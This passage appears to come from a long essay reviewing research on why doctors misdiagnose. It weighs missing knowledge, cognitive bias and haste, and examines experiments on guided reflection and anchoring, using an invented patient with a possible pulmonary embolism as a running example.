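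Diagnosis often meets the first condition but not the second. A swollen calf is a real clue to a clot, but doctors often don't learn whether they read such a clue correctly. Pelaccia and colleagues call emergency medicine an "open-loop system", in which doctors frequently don't hear the final diagnosis until well after the patient has left. The doctor who admitted the woman with the swollen calf might never have heard that she had an embolism, and would then have remembered her as another case of heart failure. This lack of feedback may be one reason practising doctors don't simply keep improving. Most of the studies in the 2017 article found that accuracy falls slightly with age, though ageing itself or outdated training could also explain the decline.

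### Cases, mixed practice and feedback

To address missing knowledge, Pelaccia and colleagues want residents to see many varied patients, with simulated cases to cover what their department doesn't offer. They think cheap simulations are good enough, because studies of heart sounds, surgical skills and critical care found no advantage for more realistic equipment. They also prefer to give learners the whole case at once, because revealing findings one at a time takes longer, which leaves time for fewer cases, and overloads novices, who have to keep the earlier findings in mind.

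The order of the cases matters too. In mixed practice, or interleaving, learners see different diseases shuffled together instead of one at a time. A student reading ten electrocardiograms of heart attacks in a row knows the answer before looking at the tenth, so never practises telling a heart attack from something else. Students who learned from mixed electrocardiograms were about 50% more accurate on new ones than students who learned one disease at a time. For breathlessness, a teacher might present cases of heart failure, pneumonia, anxiety and embolism in random order and reveal the answer after each.

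Feedback should be equally specific. If a resident misses the embolism, Pelaccia and colleagues would have the teacher point to the calf, the finding that didn't fit heart failure, rather than just advise considering more diagnoses. They would drop teaching about bias altogether.

There is little direct evidence for this programme. In 2020 Schmidt and Mamede found only six examples of mixed practice in the literature on educating health professionals, most from Norman and his associates. Pelaccia and colleagues accept that educators in emergency medicine had not explored these strategies. The experiments also tested learners on new recordings or written cases, so they don't show that patients get fewer wrong diagnoses.

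### Doctors who know the disease and still miss it

An obvious objection to this view is that doctors often miss diseases they know well. The doctors who attributed a 19-year-old's rapid breathing to anxiety had almost certainly learned that an embolism can cause it. In *Teaching critical thinking*, Royce and colleagues reject the claim that missing knowledge is the main cause of diagnostic error. *Medical knowledge and teamwork predict the quality of case summary statements* cites a finding that third-year residents make similar heuristic errors to first-year residents, despite knowing more.

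Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from the McMaster group itself. In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988) showed 100 slides of 20 common skin conditions to six family-medicine residents, six general practitioners and six dermatologists. Their error rates were 44%, 33% and 14.5%, respectively. Typical slides accounted for about 40% of errors in all three groups, after adjusting for their smaller number. If experts improved by learning the features of each disease, they should have mastered the typical cases first and erred mainly on the unusual ones. This implies the dermatologists misdiagnosed roughly one typical slide in nine. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since all three groups took longer over their wrong answers than their right ones.

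The researchers answer that doctors can have knowledge without retrieving it. Which past patient comes to mind depends partly on circumstances, such as which cases the doctor has just seen or where on the body the rash is. General practitioners in the same study misdiagnosed 46% of new typical slides, but 31% of typical slides they had viewed once, at least four weeks earlier. One viewing can hardly have taught them much about the disease, so it probably made a useful memory easier to retrieve. But these were the same slides, and a doctor almost never sees exactly the same rash twice. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989), in *The development of expertise in dermatology*, likewise attributed experts' errors on easy slides to confusion with similar earlier examples. In the 2024 papers, Norman and his co-authors blame errors more generally on a lack of access to the right knowledge, and Pelaccia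 and colleagues write that facts learned without being tied to clinical signs can stay in memory unused.

This reply is plausible, but it changes the original claim by counting knowledge the doctor has and didn't use as "missing". That is very close to what Croskerry means by a cognitive error. He would describe the first banker's effect as availability bias, and the McMaster group would describe it as retrieving the wrong example. If every mistake by a well-informed doctor counts as a failure to access knowledge, no such mistake could be evidence against the theory.

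The two sides still disagree about what to do, and trials can test that. Croskerry would train doctors to notice risky situations and stop. Norman and his colleagues would give doctors more cases to remember, each with the right diagnosis. Their reply also leaves room for a third approach. A doctor who already knows about embolism needs to recall it while he is still with the patient, rather than learn it again, and going back over her findings one by one might remind him.

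## The view that structured reflection on the case can repair a wrong diagnosis

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt of Erasmus University Rotterdam think a doctor can often repair a wrong first diagnosis by going back over the patient's findings in an orderly way. They accept much of the McMaster position. In their 2020 article, Schmidt and Mamede write that courses on reasoning or bias made little or no difference whenever researchers measured trainees' diagnoses. But they think a second look at the findings can bring to mind knowledge that the doctor has but didn't use.

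Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, explain how structured reflection might repair a wrong diagnosis using the default-interventionist account, on which a doctor keeps his first diagnosis as long as it seems good enough. Telling him to be careful gives him no reason to drop it, so he may think for longer and reach the same answer. If he has to write down what doesn't fit the diagnosis, he must look at the findings again, and he may notice one he passed over or realise he misread another. That can bring a different illness script to mind. He needs to know about the disease to do this, but he doesn't need to know the names of biases, because he is examining the patient's illness rather than his own thinking.

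### The procedure, worked through on the invented patient

In guided reflection, also called deliberate reflection, the doctor reads the case and writes down the most likely diagnosis as fast as he can without sacrificing accuracy. He then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings he would expect if it were true but that are missing from the case. Next he supposes the first diagnosis is wrong, writes down alternatives, and makes the same three lists for each. Finally he ranks the candidates and chooses one.

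For the woman with the swollen calf, the lists might look like this.

| Candidate | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening heart failure | Six years of heart failure; breathlessness; two admissions in a year for the same complaint | Only one calf is swollen, and it is sore | Swelling in the other leg; recent weight gain; worse breathing when lying flat |
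| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness; one swollen, sore calf; age and heart failure, which both raise the risk of clots | Heart failure could explain the breathlessness by itself | Sudden onset; sharp pain on breathing in; a recent operation or long spell in bed |
| Pneumonia | Breathlessness; age | Doesn't explain the calf | Fever; cough |

An embolism explains both the breathlessness and the calf symptoms, while heart failure explains only the breathlessness. The doctor should therefore rank embolism first, or at least order the scan before settling on heart failure, though the patient could have both.

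The last column also gives him things to check, so he can look at her other leg, weigh her and ask how suddenly the breathlessness began. Being able to return to the patient may matter a great deal. Mamede and Schmidt describe an experiment in which residents examined a simulator that reproduces heart and lung signs, gave a diagnosis and then verified it with a checklist. Verification helped only the residents who could examine the simulator again.

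According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, it may be important to finish the lists for one diagnosis before thinking of the next. This is easy to forget. The paper reports that when 17 residents explained the procedure in videos, 11 described it perfectly, and four of the other six didn't make this point clear.

The procedure can still fail for this patient. The doctor might attribute the calf symptoms to a knock and keep heart failure as the leading diagnosis, or he might never consider embolism.

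### Three experiments with residents

Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, gave 16 written cases to 42 internal medicine residents in north-eastern Brazil. Every resident diagnosed some simple and some complex cases by pattern recognition, and others of each kind by reflection. Over all 16 cases, reflection made no significant difference. Residents did equally well with both approaches on the simple cases, but their diagnoses of the complex ones were more accurate when they reflected. Mamede and Schmidt later put the relative gain on complex cases, in this experiment and another with residents, at close to 40% or more, so a resident who would have solved five complex cases out of ten by pattern recognition would solve about seven by reflection. The difference in reflection's effect between simple and complex cases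 was only just statistically significant.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues tested whether reflection could undo a bias they had induced. They recruited 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged the diagnoses given for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled cases they had just seen but had different diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed those four again, using reflection. The table shows the average scores out of 4.

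| Residents | Quick diagnosis, other cases | Quick diagnosis, misleadingly similar cases | Similar cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the cases that looked familiar, as availability bias predicts, and reflection recovered most of the loss. The first-year residents did better on those cases than on the others, so they showed no sign of the bias, yet their scores also rose after reflection. This suggests that going back over a case may improve diagnoses whether or not a bias caused the original mistake.

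Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, induced the bias in a more lifelike way. They asked 38 residents to read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in a seemingly unrelated study, the residents diagnosed eight cases. Two resembled the disease they had read about, and two resembled the other disease. Average accuracy was 0.56 on the first pair and 0.70 on the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the residents reflected on the first pair, their accuracy rose to 0.71.

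Reflection may not have fully removed the bias. The residents reflected only on the misleading cases, and if reflection would also have raised their 0.70 on the other cases, the bias may still have been lowering their scores. Both experiments also lacked a group that diagnosed the cases a second time without reflecting. The bias doesn't always appear, either, since a later experiment with 117 residents in several hospitals used Mamede's method to induce it and found no significant effect.

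### Whether the lists do the work

*Think Twice*, a later experiment by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, compared reflection with a plain second look. The researchers tested 167 physicians immediately after their Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. Each physician worked through eight difficult written cases, giving a first diagnosis, then seeing the same case again and giving a final one. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to do one of four things during this second look.

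| During the second look | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the case without instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| List findings for the diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |

Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26, a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so Mamede and colleagues concluded that returning to the case was enough to improve accuracy. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2017 review, which held that reflection works much better when a procedure makes doctors search for flaws in their first judgement. The physicians who listed only supporting findings improved most, although Mamede and Schmidt's explanation implies that searching for contrary evidence should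 help most.

The lists may still help. The physicians who only reread the case gained least, and with about 40 in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for the lists. No group had to write down alternative diagnoses. Mamede and colleagues think this may explain why the gain was smaller than in the earlier experiments, in which physicians reflected for five to seven minutes per case instead of about two. They also say that the full procedure takes too much time and effort for real clinical settings.

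Even after the second look, the average score was only 0.26. The researchers had chosen cases on which earlier participants had scored about 0.3 to 0.4, because easy cases leave few mistakes to repair. All eight cases had appeared in the group's previous studies with residents. The experiments that favour reflection therefore share researchers and, to some extent, cases, so they provide less independent support than the same number of unrelated experiments would.

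### The comparison with first impressions

Most of these experiments compare reflection with an instruction to answer quickly. Doctors usually form a first idea and then check it by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests. If the instruction suppresses that checking, reflection may only restore what the doctor would have done anyway. The gain would then be smaller in a hospital than in the experiment.

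The problem of an artificially hurried first answer varies between experiments. The Swiss physicians took an average of 145 seconds over their supposedly quick first diagnosis, longer than the 108 seconds they spent on the second look. They had evidently already done some deliberate thinking and still improved a little, so hurry can't easily explain their gain.

Ilgen, Bowen and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic performance and the utility of clinical vignette-based assessment*, found that reflection and first impressions led to about equally accurate diagnoses in a much larger group. They randomly assigned 393 medical students, trainees and senior doctors either to trust a sense of familiarity and give the first plausible diagnosis, or to summarise the case, list alternative diagnoses and only then decide which best fitted the findings. An earlier experiment by the same team, with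 a similar design, had found that reflection helped.

Mamede and Schmidt attribute such conflicts to when participants reflected. They sorted 31 empirical studies by whether participants reflected while forming a diagnosis, while checking one, or throughout. Reflection usually helped when participants were checking a diagnosis, but listing a patient's features before forming one did not, perhaps because a doctor with no hypothesis collects features that don't belong together. In two studies of electrocardiograms, students did best when they formed a first impression and then checked it against a list of features. On this explanation, Ilgen's participants gained nothing because they reflected from the start and had no first answer to examine.

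The explanation is reasonable, and the electrocardiogram studies directly support it. But Mamede and Schmidt proposed it after the results were known, and with only 31 studies that differ in many ways, other ways of sorting them might fit the results equally well. A better test would be an experiment by another team in which people write a first diagnosis and then check it with the full procedure.

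### Students who listed the right answer and chose another

For her doctorate, Kathryn Lambe, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, ran such an experiment with 186 fourth- and fifth-year medical students (*Dual Process Interventions for Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Students and Junior Doctors*, 2018). Each had an hour to diagnose four written cases based on real patients. The correct diagnoses were appendicitis, an amoebic liver infection, colon cancer and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves.

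Lambe randomly assigned the students to three groups. The 64 students in the control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind and rated their confidence. The other students did the same, then filled in a guided reflection table and chose a final diagnosis. Of these, 58 had to name two alternatives and 64 had to name six.

| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
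|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Reflection did not improve the final diagnoses. The procedure looks much better in the last column largely because the control group could give only one answer. Lambe acknowledges this flaw and recommends that future studies let the control group list as many diagnoses as they like. The flaw doesn't affect the final diagnoses, since every student gave only one.

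The gap between the last two columns shows that in nearly three cases out of ten, students who reflected had written down the correct diagnosis and then chose a different one. A complete lack of knowledge can't explain those errors, since the students had thought of the right disease, but they may not have known enough to judge which findings mattered most. A doctor would make the same mistake if she listed embolism for the woman with the swollen calf but didn't realise how much the calf counts against heart failure. The result also fits the parallel account of dual-process theory, on which a person can have the better answer available and still prefer the first.

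Lambe reports that students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of the 70 changes she counted, 30 corrected a wrong diagnosis and 40 replaced a right one with a wrong one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The count apparently leaves out switches between two wrong diagnoses, so students may have changed their minds somewhat more often than the 83% suggests. She also cites a study in which residents taking an American certification exam did better, changing answers from wrong to right twice as often as from right to wrong.

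Confidence barely changed in either reflection group, although Lambe had also worried that reflection might make people overconfident. A student who struggles to think of six alternatives might conclude that none are worth considering. The students who had to name six alternatives produced only about three on average.

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), the published version of the experiment, offers two possible reasons for the result. Students may already work slowly and analytically, in which case their "first impressions" weren't really intuitive and reflection added little. The cases, though hard, also didn't involve a second disease, and earlier experiments had found gains mainly on complex cases. In addition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, so it was too small to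 detect a modest one reliably.

An earlier trial had a better outcome. In *Effect of enhanced analytic reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Myung and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned fourth-year students to two groups for a practical exam in which people trained to act as patients presented four cases. One group had to list possible diagnoses and the findings compatible and incompatible with each. Lambe and colleagues count this among the studies in which guided reflection improved accuracy. The exam was closer to real practice than a written case because the students had to question and examine someone. Two other experiments had worse results for students. Hartigan and colleagues describe one in which students who reflected on their first diagnoses hardly improved. In the other, residents who deliberated consciously did better on complex cases, but students became less accurate.

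The pooled results in the systematic reviews favour guided reflection more than Lambe's experiment does.

### Reflection as a way of learning

Reflecting on one case might also teach doctors something that helps with later patients. Schmidt and Mamede report several experiments in which students practised on cases that looked alike but had different diagnoses, such as chest pain with different causes. Students who used guided reflection during practice later diagnosed new cases of the same or related diseases better than those who had practised more conventionally.

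In *Effects of free, cued and modelled reflection on medical students' diagnostic competence*, Ibiapina, Mamede and colleagues (2014) studied how much guidance students need, using an experiment with 58 fifth-year and 57 sixth-year students. In free reflection, students worked through the procedure without help. In cued reflection, the researchers told them which diagnoses to consider. In modelled reflection, students studied an expert's completed analysis of the case. Ibiapina and colleagues found that the cued and modelled versions taught students more than free reflection, with less effort.

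The more useful versions gave students what they lacked. A novice who reflects alone may never think of the right disease, or may think of it and misjudge the evidence, as many of Lambe's students did. An expert's worked example shows which findings separate one disease from another. For students, then, the best form of reflection looks much like the teaching with contrasting cases that the McMaster group recommends. Mamede has since moved further in that direction. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria) reports a trial of training residents to tell similar diseases apart. But a benefit to later diagnoses doesn't show that a working doctor who fills in the lists will correct a mistake in the current case.

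### Which doctors and which cases

Mamede and Schmidt expect reflection to help only when the doctor might make a mistake but knows enough to correct it. If the case is easy, the first answer is usually right. If it is far beyond the doctor's knowledge, as some cases were for students, rereading the findings won't help. That leaves cases of middling difficulty, and the same case can be too easy for a specialist and too hard for a student. The prediction fits the experiments fairly well, but it is hard to test unless researchers say in advance which cases fall in the middle. Otherwise they can explain any failure of reflection by calling the cases too easy or too hard.

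Doctors face the same difficulty on the ward, because a wrong diagnosis feels like a right one. In one experiment that Mamede and Schmidt describe, physicians could choose whether to revise their diagnoses. They revised only 8%, although only about 60% of the diagnoses were correct. Reflection raised scores on the revised diagnoses from 0.64 to 0.90, but the average over all cases rose only from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2 because the physicians revised so few.

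Junior doctors may be willing to reflect when someone offers them a tool. In another part of her thesis, Lambe asked trainees in psychiatry and general practice to think aloud while diagnosing complex psychiatric cases, with an optional guided reflection tool. Most used it and thought it would suit ambiguous or complex cases in real practice. But they knew a researcher was watching, and the tool was already in front of them. The doctor who admitted the woman with the swollen calf had no such tool and thought her case was routine.

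Stephen Pauker and John Wong, physicians at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, raised the same problem in an editorial on the 2010 experiment, according to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010). They objected that Mamede's team had not considered the extra time reflection takes. They thought doctors would have to use it selectively, and that nobody had shown how to tell when a useful shortcut becomes a harmful bias. Requiring reflection for everyone admitted with breathlessness would remove the need to judge case by case, but at six minutes each, the full procedure would take two hours for 20 patients. The shorter second look in the Swiss experiment would take a little over half an hour.

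## Whether misdiagnosis comes from haste, bias or missing knowledge

Whether two hours of reflection for 20 patients would be worthwhile depends on why doctors misdiagnose. The doctor who admitted the woman with the swollen calf might have hurried. He might have given too much weight to "known heart failure" on the triage note. Or he might not have known that a single swollen leg points to a clot. Haste and bias are separate explanations, since a doctor can anchor on a diagnosis and then spend half an hour gathering support for it. Arguments about diagnostic error often conflate the two because many writers treat biases as a product of fast thinking.

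Each explanation, taken on its own, predicts something different when researchers change one thing at a time.

| What researchers change | If haste causes errors | If bias causes errors | If missing knowledge causes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask doctors to take longer | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises only if doctors use the time to doubt their first idea | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Put a misleading diagnosis in front of them | Accuracy falls mainly among hurried doctors | Accuracy falls, even among doctors who know the right disease | Accuracy falls mainly among doctors who can't tell the two diseases apart |
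| Teach the findings that separate similar diseases | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy rises for those diseases and no others |

Few researchers blame haste, bias or missing knowledge alone, and one error can have several causes. A hurried doctor may rely on the triage note because he has no time to examine the patient's leg, and a doctor who knows little about clots has little basis for questioning the note.

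### Instructions to slow down

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, tested the haste explanation on second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools, who volunteered after taking a national licensing exam. The residents diagnosed 20 internal medicine cases on a computer. The researchers asked 96 residents in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 others in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group spent 69 seconds on each case and got 44.5% right, while the careful group spent 89 seconds and got 45.0% right.

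The extra 20 seconds made no measurable difference, but the researchers didn't assign residents to the groups at random. If the 2011 volunteers were weaker, that could have hidden a benefit from their extra care. The quick group was also told to avoid mistakes and still took more than a minute per case. The result is good evidence that a general request for more care achieves little, but poor evidence about doctors who are rushing.

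Ilgen's team removed the weakness about the groups by using random assignment in *Comparing diagnostic performance and the utility of clinical vignette-based assessment*. First impressions and a more analytical procedure still led to about equally accurate diagnoses. But as in the Canadian comparison, nobody was working against a clock. The team was originally interested in exams. In *Adjusting Our Lens*, Ilgen, Bowen and colleagues (2011) wanted to know whether testing conditions that encourage different modes of reasoning would better measure trainees' skill.

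In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) sent two written cases to emergency physicians in a Philadelphia health system and asked for the three most likely diagnoses in each. Some physicians had 62 seconds to read a case, with a countdown on the screen, and the others had no time limit. Very few physicians thought of the intended diagnosis in one case, a scarring disease of the lungs, so Monick and Zhang analysed only the other, a pulmonary embolism, which 39 physicians diagnosed.

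The time limit did not significantly change how many physicians put embolism somewhere on their list. Among the 32 who listed it, those under the time limit were more likely to put it first, which is the opposite of what the haste explanation predicts. Their odds of doing so were 13 times as high, but the estimate is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 121. The result may also depend on the kind of case, because physicians short of time may write down whatever the case most strongly suggests, which here was the right answer. The same habit would have led them to the wrong diagnosis on a case like the invented patient's, which most strongly suggests heart failure.

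Monick and Zhang also varied the wording. One version of the embolism case opened with terms that doctors associate with the disease, like "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same facts through the text in plainer words, as "blood-tinged sputum" and a heart rate of 110. Physicians who read the first version were more likely to name embolism and to rank it first. Every emergency physician knows that blood-tinged sputum is hemoptysis, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. Croskerry would call it a framing effect. The McMaster group could reply that the familiar words made it easier to recall a stored picture of embolism, which is how they think expertise normally works.

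### Why slow answers are often wrong

The Canadian residents spent an average of 17 seconds longer on cases they got wrong than on cases they got right. Hard cases take longer and produce more errors, so wrong answers would tend to be slow even if extra time always helped. The difference therefore doesn't show that quick diagnoses are better.

Suppose a doctor spends 60 seconds on each of ten easy cases and gets nine right, then 120 seconds on each of ten hard cases and gets three right. Her correct diagnoses took 75 seconds on average, and her wrong ones took 112.5. If she instead spends another 30 seconds on each hard case and gets five right, the extra time has helped her, even though her wrong diagnoses still took longer on average (135 seconds) than her correct ones (about 92).

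Differences between doctors can produce the same pattern, because those who know more may be both quicker and more accurate. In the Canadian experiment, residents with higher exam scores tended to be more accurate. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, therefore compared each doctor's times for correct and wrong diagnoses. They asked 117 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States to diagnose eight cases, and adjusted the times for case length. Residents took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over wrong ones. That gap can't come from better doctors also being faster.

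Case difficulty can still explain the result, because the same case may be easy for one resident and hard for another. Staal and her co-authors think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since residents judged their own performance badly. Those with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate. Residents also wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

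That argument is weak, because it mostly concerns differences between residents, and the residents' ratings of individual cases point the other way. The same resident was about 12 percentage points more confident in correct diagnoses than in wrong ones, and rated the correctly diagnosed cases as less complex and less effortful. This would be expected if the wrong answers came mostly from cases that the resident found hard. The 2021 experiment is still evidence against the claim that errors are typically rushed answers, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the residents had spent longer on the cases they got wrong.

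The study also offers weak evidence that biased errors may differ from other errors. The attempt to induce availability bias failed overall, but in a few cases some residents did give the misleading diagnosis. They took 115 seconds to reach it, as long as they took to reach correct diagnoses, compared with 136 seconds for other errors. Only 28 residents made biased errors, and the difference could be chance. If it is real, biased diagnoses come as easily as correct ones, and doctors who slow down only when a case feels hard will miss them. Staal and colleagues also warn against slowing down on every case, because doctors who reopen correct diagnoses may order tests that their patients don't need.

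### Judging bias after the fact

The claim that bias causes most misdiagnosis rests heavily on reviews of real errors. In a much-cited 2005 review, Mark Graber and two colleagues found that the most common cause of diagnostic error in internal medicine was faulty synthesis, in which doctors put the available information together wrongly. This category, like those in the Swiss records, doesn't separate bias from missing knowledge.

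Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, identify two further problems with such reviews. The first is that many cover only errors. If reviewers find premature closure in 70 of 100 wrong diagnoses, they might have found it in 70 of 100 correct ones too. Doctors routinely stop looking once they have a good answer, and they are usually right to. The second problem is hindsight, since reviewers usually know how the case ended.

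In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured how much the apparent outcome of a case affects the biases physicians see in it. They asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of a doctor working up a patient and to tick the biases they saw on a list. Half of the accounts ended by implying that the diagnosis was right, and the other half by implying that it was wrong. Physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases between 73% and 125% more often after an apparent error.

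The physicians also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, an American organisation devoted to preventing diagnostic error, so they were not new to the subject.

A reviewer who knows that the woman with the swollen calf had a clot will see anchoring in the first line of her notes. If she had turned out to have heart failure and a bruised leg, the same reviewer might have seen an efficient diagnosis. The experiment shows that experts can't reliably find biases by reading about a case afterwards, but it doesn't show that biases are rare or harmless. The experts' unreliability undermines the percentages that proponents of bias training quote. The experiment doesn't support the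 McMaster group either, because a reviewer judging whether a doctor lacked knowledge would also know the outcome.

### Heart failure on the triage note

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for bias in which tests doctors ordered, rather than asking anyone to name a bias. Their records cover 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, all by patients with heart failure who had come in because they were short of breath. Before the doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and only breathlessness in the rest.

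Ly and his co-authors adjusted for age, other illnesses, severity of heart failure and several risk factors for clots. They also compared patients of the same doctor with one another.

| Outcome | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average wait for that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered the blood test for heart strain | 78.0% | 71.1% |
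| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

On these figures, patients in the two groups were about equally likely to have an embolism, but doctors looked for it less and found it later when the nurse had written "heart failure". This is hard to explain by missing knowledge, since the same doctor knew the same things about embolism in both kinds of visit. Ly had earlier found a similar effect from availability bias in the same hospital system. Doctors who had recently had a patient with an embolism tested later patients for it more often.

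But nurses don't mention heart failure at random. The patients whose entries mentioned it had had the disease longer, been hospitalised for it more often and had fewer known risk factors for clots. The researchers could adjust for those differences, but not for things the records left out, such as swelling in both legs, which would point to heart failure. Some patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that it felt like their heart failure again, so the doctor may have been responding to the patient, not the nurse's entry. Ly and his co-authors reply that, if so, the mention would have predicted fewer embolisms over the following month, and it didn't. That reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because the confidence interval runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer embolisms to 0.36 more, a wide range when the base rate is 1.1%. Doctors who test less may also leave some embolisms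 undiscovered.

The evidence on testing is much firmer than the evidence on late diagnosis. In the about 4,400 visits with an entry mentioning heart failure, doctors diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in about two patients (0.05%, unadjusted). At the rate for the other visits, they would have diagnosed about eleven.

The adjusted gap of 0.15 percentage points also limits how much harm this one phrase could have done, since it amounts to about seven late diagnoses in eight years. Over the same period, doctors diagnosed roughly 940 embolisms in these patients after they had left the emergency department but within a month of the visit. Ly and colleagues accept that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other factors. But a triage entry is only one of many things a doctor can anchor on, and all of these patients had heart failure in their medical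 records.

### Anchoring or confirmation

If a misleading phrase changes what doctors do, anchoring may not be the cause. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that researchers often confuse anchoring with confirmation bias. Both can leave a doctor stuck on a wrong diagnosis, but even an irrelevant number can cause anchoring, whereas confirmation bias requires someone to have a hypothesis they favour.

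Martínez and Martínez comment on an experiment in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient influenced physicians. They accept that result but dispute that it shows anchoring. The suggestion named a disease, so it may have led the physicians to look for signs of that disease. The researchers also did not record what the physicians suspected before they heard the suggestion, so nobody can tell whether it changed their minds or only strengthened an existing suspicion.

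To separate the two, Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with four groups. Some physicians would get a meaningless cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others a cue that suggests a disease. Half the physicians given each cue would write down their own hypotheses before the cue and half afterwards. Martínez and Martínez also recommend recording which tests physicians order. A physician who orders mainly tests that could support the suggested diagnosis, and few that could exclude it, is showing confirmation bias.

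By that standard, the veterans' data look more like confirmation bias than anchoring, because doctors who read "heart failure" ordered more blood tests for heart strain, which can support that diagnosis, and fewer tests that could reveal an embolism. But the blood test is also routine in assessing breathlessness, so this is only suggestive.

Martínez and Martínez offer no new data, and one of their premises is shaky. They cite reviews that attribute more diagnostic failures to premature closure and related biases than to missing knowledge, but the experiment by Zwaan and her co-authors, which they also cite, gives good reason to distrust such reviews. Their most useful point, which the McMaster group also makes, is that such biases can affect deliberate thinking as well as intuition. They add that people adjust too little from an anchor even when they think hard. If so, bias can cause errors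 that extra time won't remove.

### Practice on look-alike diseases

Mamede and colleagues directly tested whether missing knowledge explains misdiagnosis in their "immunising" experiment, with 91 second-year internal medicine residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. In a two-hour session, each resident practised on one of two groups of look-alike diseases, either causes of chronic diarrhoea or causes of jaundice. Residents diagnosed written cases, listed the findings for and against several alternatives, much as in guided reflection, and identified the findings that distinguish the alternatives. They then compared their answers with a version prepared by four experts and marked the distinguishing findings they had missed.

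A week later the residents took part in two studies they believed were unrelated. In the first, they judged how likely a stated diagnosis was in each of several cases. Some residents saw a case of inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, and others saw a case of viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. In the second, they all diagnosed the same six new cases. Three looked like bowel disease and three looked like hepatitis, but none of the patients had either. A resident who had just seen hepatitis would be tempted to diagnose it again in the jaundice cases.

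The table arranges the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by whether the residents had practised on the diseases in question.

| Test cases | Practised on these diseases | Practised on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Resembled the case they had just seen | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Did not resemble it | 0.41 | 0.36 |

After a misleading case, residents who had practised on the relevant diseases diagnosed much more accurately than those who had not, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They repeated the diagnosis from the misleading case in about one in ten later cases, compared with one in five for the other residents. Mamede and her co-authors conclude that specific knowledge protected residents against availability bias.

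The bottom row of the table weakens that conclusion. The residents whom the researchers call "non-immunised" had also practised, but on the diseases in that row. Practice therefore seems to have added 0.16 after a misleading case and 0.05 without one. If practice protected against bias, it should help more after a misleading case. It did in this sample, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size, judging by the researchers' own statistics. The researchers also attributed the gap between the non-immunised residents' 0.24 and their 0.41 on the other cases to bias, but some of it probably reflects lack of practice.

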